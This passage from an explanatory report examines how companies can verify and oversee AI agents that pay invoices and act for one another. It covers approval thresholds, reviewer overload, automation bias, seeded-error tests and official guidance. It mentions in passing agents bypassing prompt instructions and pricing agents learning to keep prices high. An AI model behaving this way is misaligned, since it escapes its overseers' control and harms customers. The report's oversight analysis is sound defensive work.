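An auditor who checks an agent's authority at noon will find it invalid if a manager withdrew it at 9:20, even though the agent may have acted properly at 9:10. Li and Xia would therefore require a record of whether the grant was valid when the agent acted. The parties' policy must also settle whether a later withdrawal invalidates earlier actions, because a company that discovers a stolen key may want to reject everything the thief signed before anyone noticed.

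Li and Xia would require evidence that outsiders can verify only when three conditions hold: the claim depends on evidence or authority in more than one organisation, someone has to rely on it without its producer controlling both the claim and the proof, and people must still be able to check it after a withdrawal, an outage or a dispute. The company's own check of the $2,000 limit meets none of these, so its local records are enough. The supplier's claim to have delivered the goods can meet all three. Li and Xia built no system and ran no experiments, so their argument about what companies should exchange doesn't show that exchanging it would reduce fraud or disputes.

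### Human approval as a control

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything users have asked to approve. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments, so a person would have to approve every routine bill. But elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. A company therefore has to choose its own threshold.

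For the invoice, the user has already authorised payment of a single bill of up to $2,000. Approval by a second person helps most when the facts differ from what the user expected, such as when the account number is new, the amount exceeds the limit, or no delivery matches the invoice.

Repeated requests can tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and South expects users to face thousands of requests. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right and stop forming their own view of the task, which psychologists call automation bias. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills needed to notice errors.

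Simple arithmetic can show that a reviewer has too little time, before anyone measures the reviewer's behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays 400 bills a day and one employee has six hours to approve them, or 54 seconds each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the employee can check only 90 bills and would have to approve most of the 400 without a proper check. If software instead paid the bills that match both a grant and a delivery, and sent the employee the 40 exceptions, the review would take two hours and 40 minutes.

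Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long reviewers spend on a request and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. IMDA also recommends monitoring override rates, but a low rate could mean either that the agents make few mistakes or that reviewers often approve requests without checking them.

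A company can use seeded errors to tell whether reviewers miss bad requests because they have too little time or because the approval screen lacks the information they need. It slips requests it knows are wrong into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose it seeds 40 duplicate invoices over three months and the reviewers stop 28 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The company then gives the same 40 to comparable reviewers who have plenty of time. If they catch 38, the workload is probably at fault. If they also catch about 28, the approval screen may not show the information that reveals a duplicate, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't help.

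The payment software has to block the invoices seeded with errors even if a reviewer approves them. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the company thought to include. A team that catches every duplicate invoice may still miss a convincing change of bank account. Reid and colleagues recommend seeded errors and load limits but don't measure how much either improves review.

Sorting actions by risk keeps the number of approvals manageable. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, divided its internal IT requests according to how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent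 doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licensing but no error rates. The categories are also harder to separate than they look. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but a reset that lets an impostor into an account can do damage that a second reset won't undo.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short while making the risk clear. If a supplier's bank account has changed, the screen could show the old and new numbers, the email the new one came from, and a note that nobody has phoned the supplier. Software should enforce the approval step, since an agent can forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt. The reviewer also needs to be able to stop the agent, not only refuse a single request.

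### Official guidance and law

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project and ask the public how it should handle delegation. The other main texts are Singapore's framework, OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, the EU AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries.

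| Text | Status | Treatment of delegation between agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper (Booth and colleagues) | Draft for comment, not binding | Asks how agents should act "on behalf of" others and how to tie their actions to human authorisation |
| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | Advisory | Recommends limited authority and a clear record of each delegation |
| OWASP's list | Advisory | Reid and colleagues cite it for checking authority again at every privileged action |
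| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Assessment of evidence, not binding | Identifies interactions between agents as a further source of risk but sets no rules |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with duties that start in stages | Has no specific rules on one agent delegating to another |

The NIST project would produce a practice guide with worked examples, not regulations. It would cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. The guide would therefore help the company with its own four agents but do little about an unknown agent that sends it a bill. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, was due to discuss the feedback and NIST's next steps at an Identiverse industry event in November 2026.

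Singapore's framework goes furthest on delegation. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance. IMDA recommends that people be unable to give an agent more authority than they have, and that authority generally be non-transferable. A strict reading of the second recommendation would stop the intake agent from passing on the user's grant. On a more workable reading, the payment agent should receive its own narrower grant, traceable to the user, and should never use the intake agent's. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when agents create sub-agents.

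The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying a supplier's invoice. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and the people overseeing them must be able to stop them and stay alert to automation bias. If a hiring system consisted of several agents, these duties would still apply, but the company would have to work out for itself how they apply to each handoff.

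### Contracts and standards, or legal duties

The case for relying on contracts and standards is strongest when both companies have agreed to deal with each other. They know what they are buying, can define "authorised" to suit the transaction, and can revise the definition after a mistake. A law would be slower to change and might lock in a poor control. For example, a legal requirement that a person approve every payment could produce the reflexive approvals it was meant to prevent.

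Voluntary systems can also spread widely. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Its use became almost universal. But nobody has built the equivalent for agents. Commercial agent providers have no incentive to issue identities to agents they don't run, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. If vendors each build their own identity system, as South fears, companies will have to connect them one by one and manage different weaknesses in each.

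Reid and colleagues compare shared rules for agents to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because both countries follow a common international framework. The comparison supports shared rules but not purely voluntary ones, since the aviation framework rests on a treaty and on national laws that airlines must obey.

Contracts offer the least protection to people who are not party to them. If sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit because their customers pay more. Each seller would therefore gain by not monitoring its agent closely, so Reid and colleagues want the marketplace to make monitoring compulsory. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also gain from high prices. Companies also have a reason not to report failures that could embarrass them, even when a report would help others avoid the same mistake. These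 incentives are good reasons for legal duties to monitor agents and report incidents.

Legal duties also have limits. Someone who hides an agent's owner won't comply with a law on registering agents, and the agent may be running in another country. Harm from diffuse causation is especially hard to address, because the person harmed may find no decisive contributor to sue. Lawmakers could make every company liable for its own agents regardless of fault, which would make compensation easier to obtain but would also penalise careful companies. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide how far existing law covers such cases. For identity, they suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to act. This would supply the missing service without first requiring anyone to use it.

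The need for a new law depends largely on whether the people who could be harmed can negotiate. A company and its supplier can agree in advance who repays a duplicate invoice, so a new law would add little. A customer who pays an inflated price in a marketplace where agents set prices has no such agreement, and may never learn that the agents affected the price.
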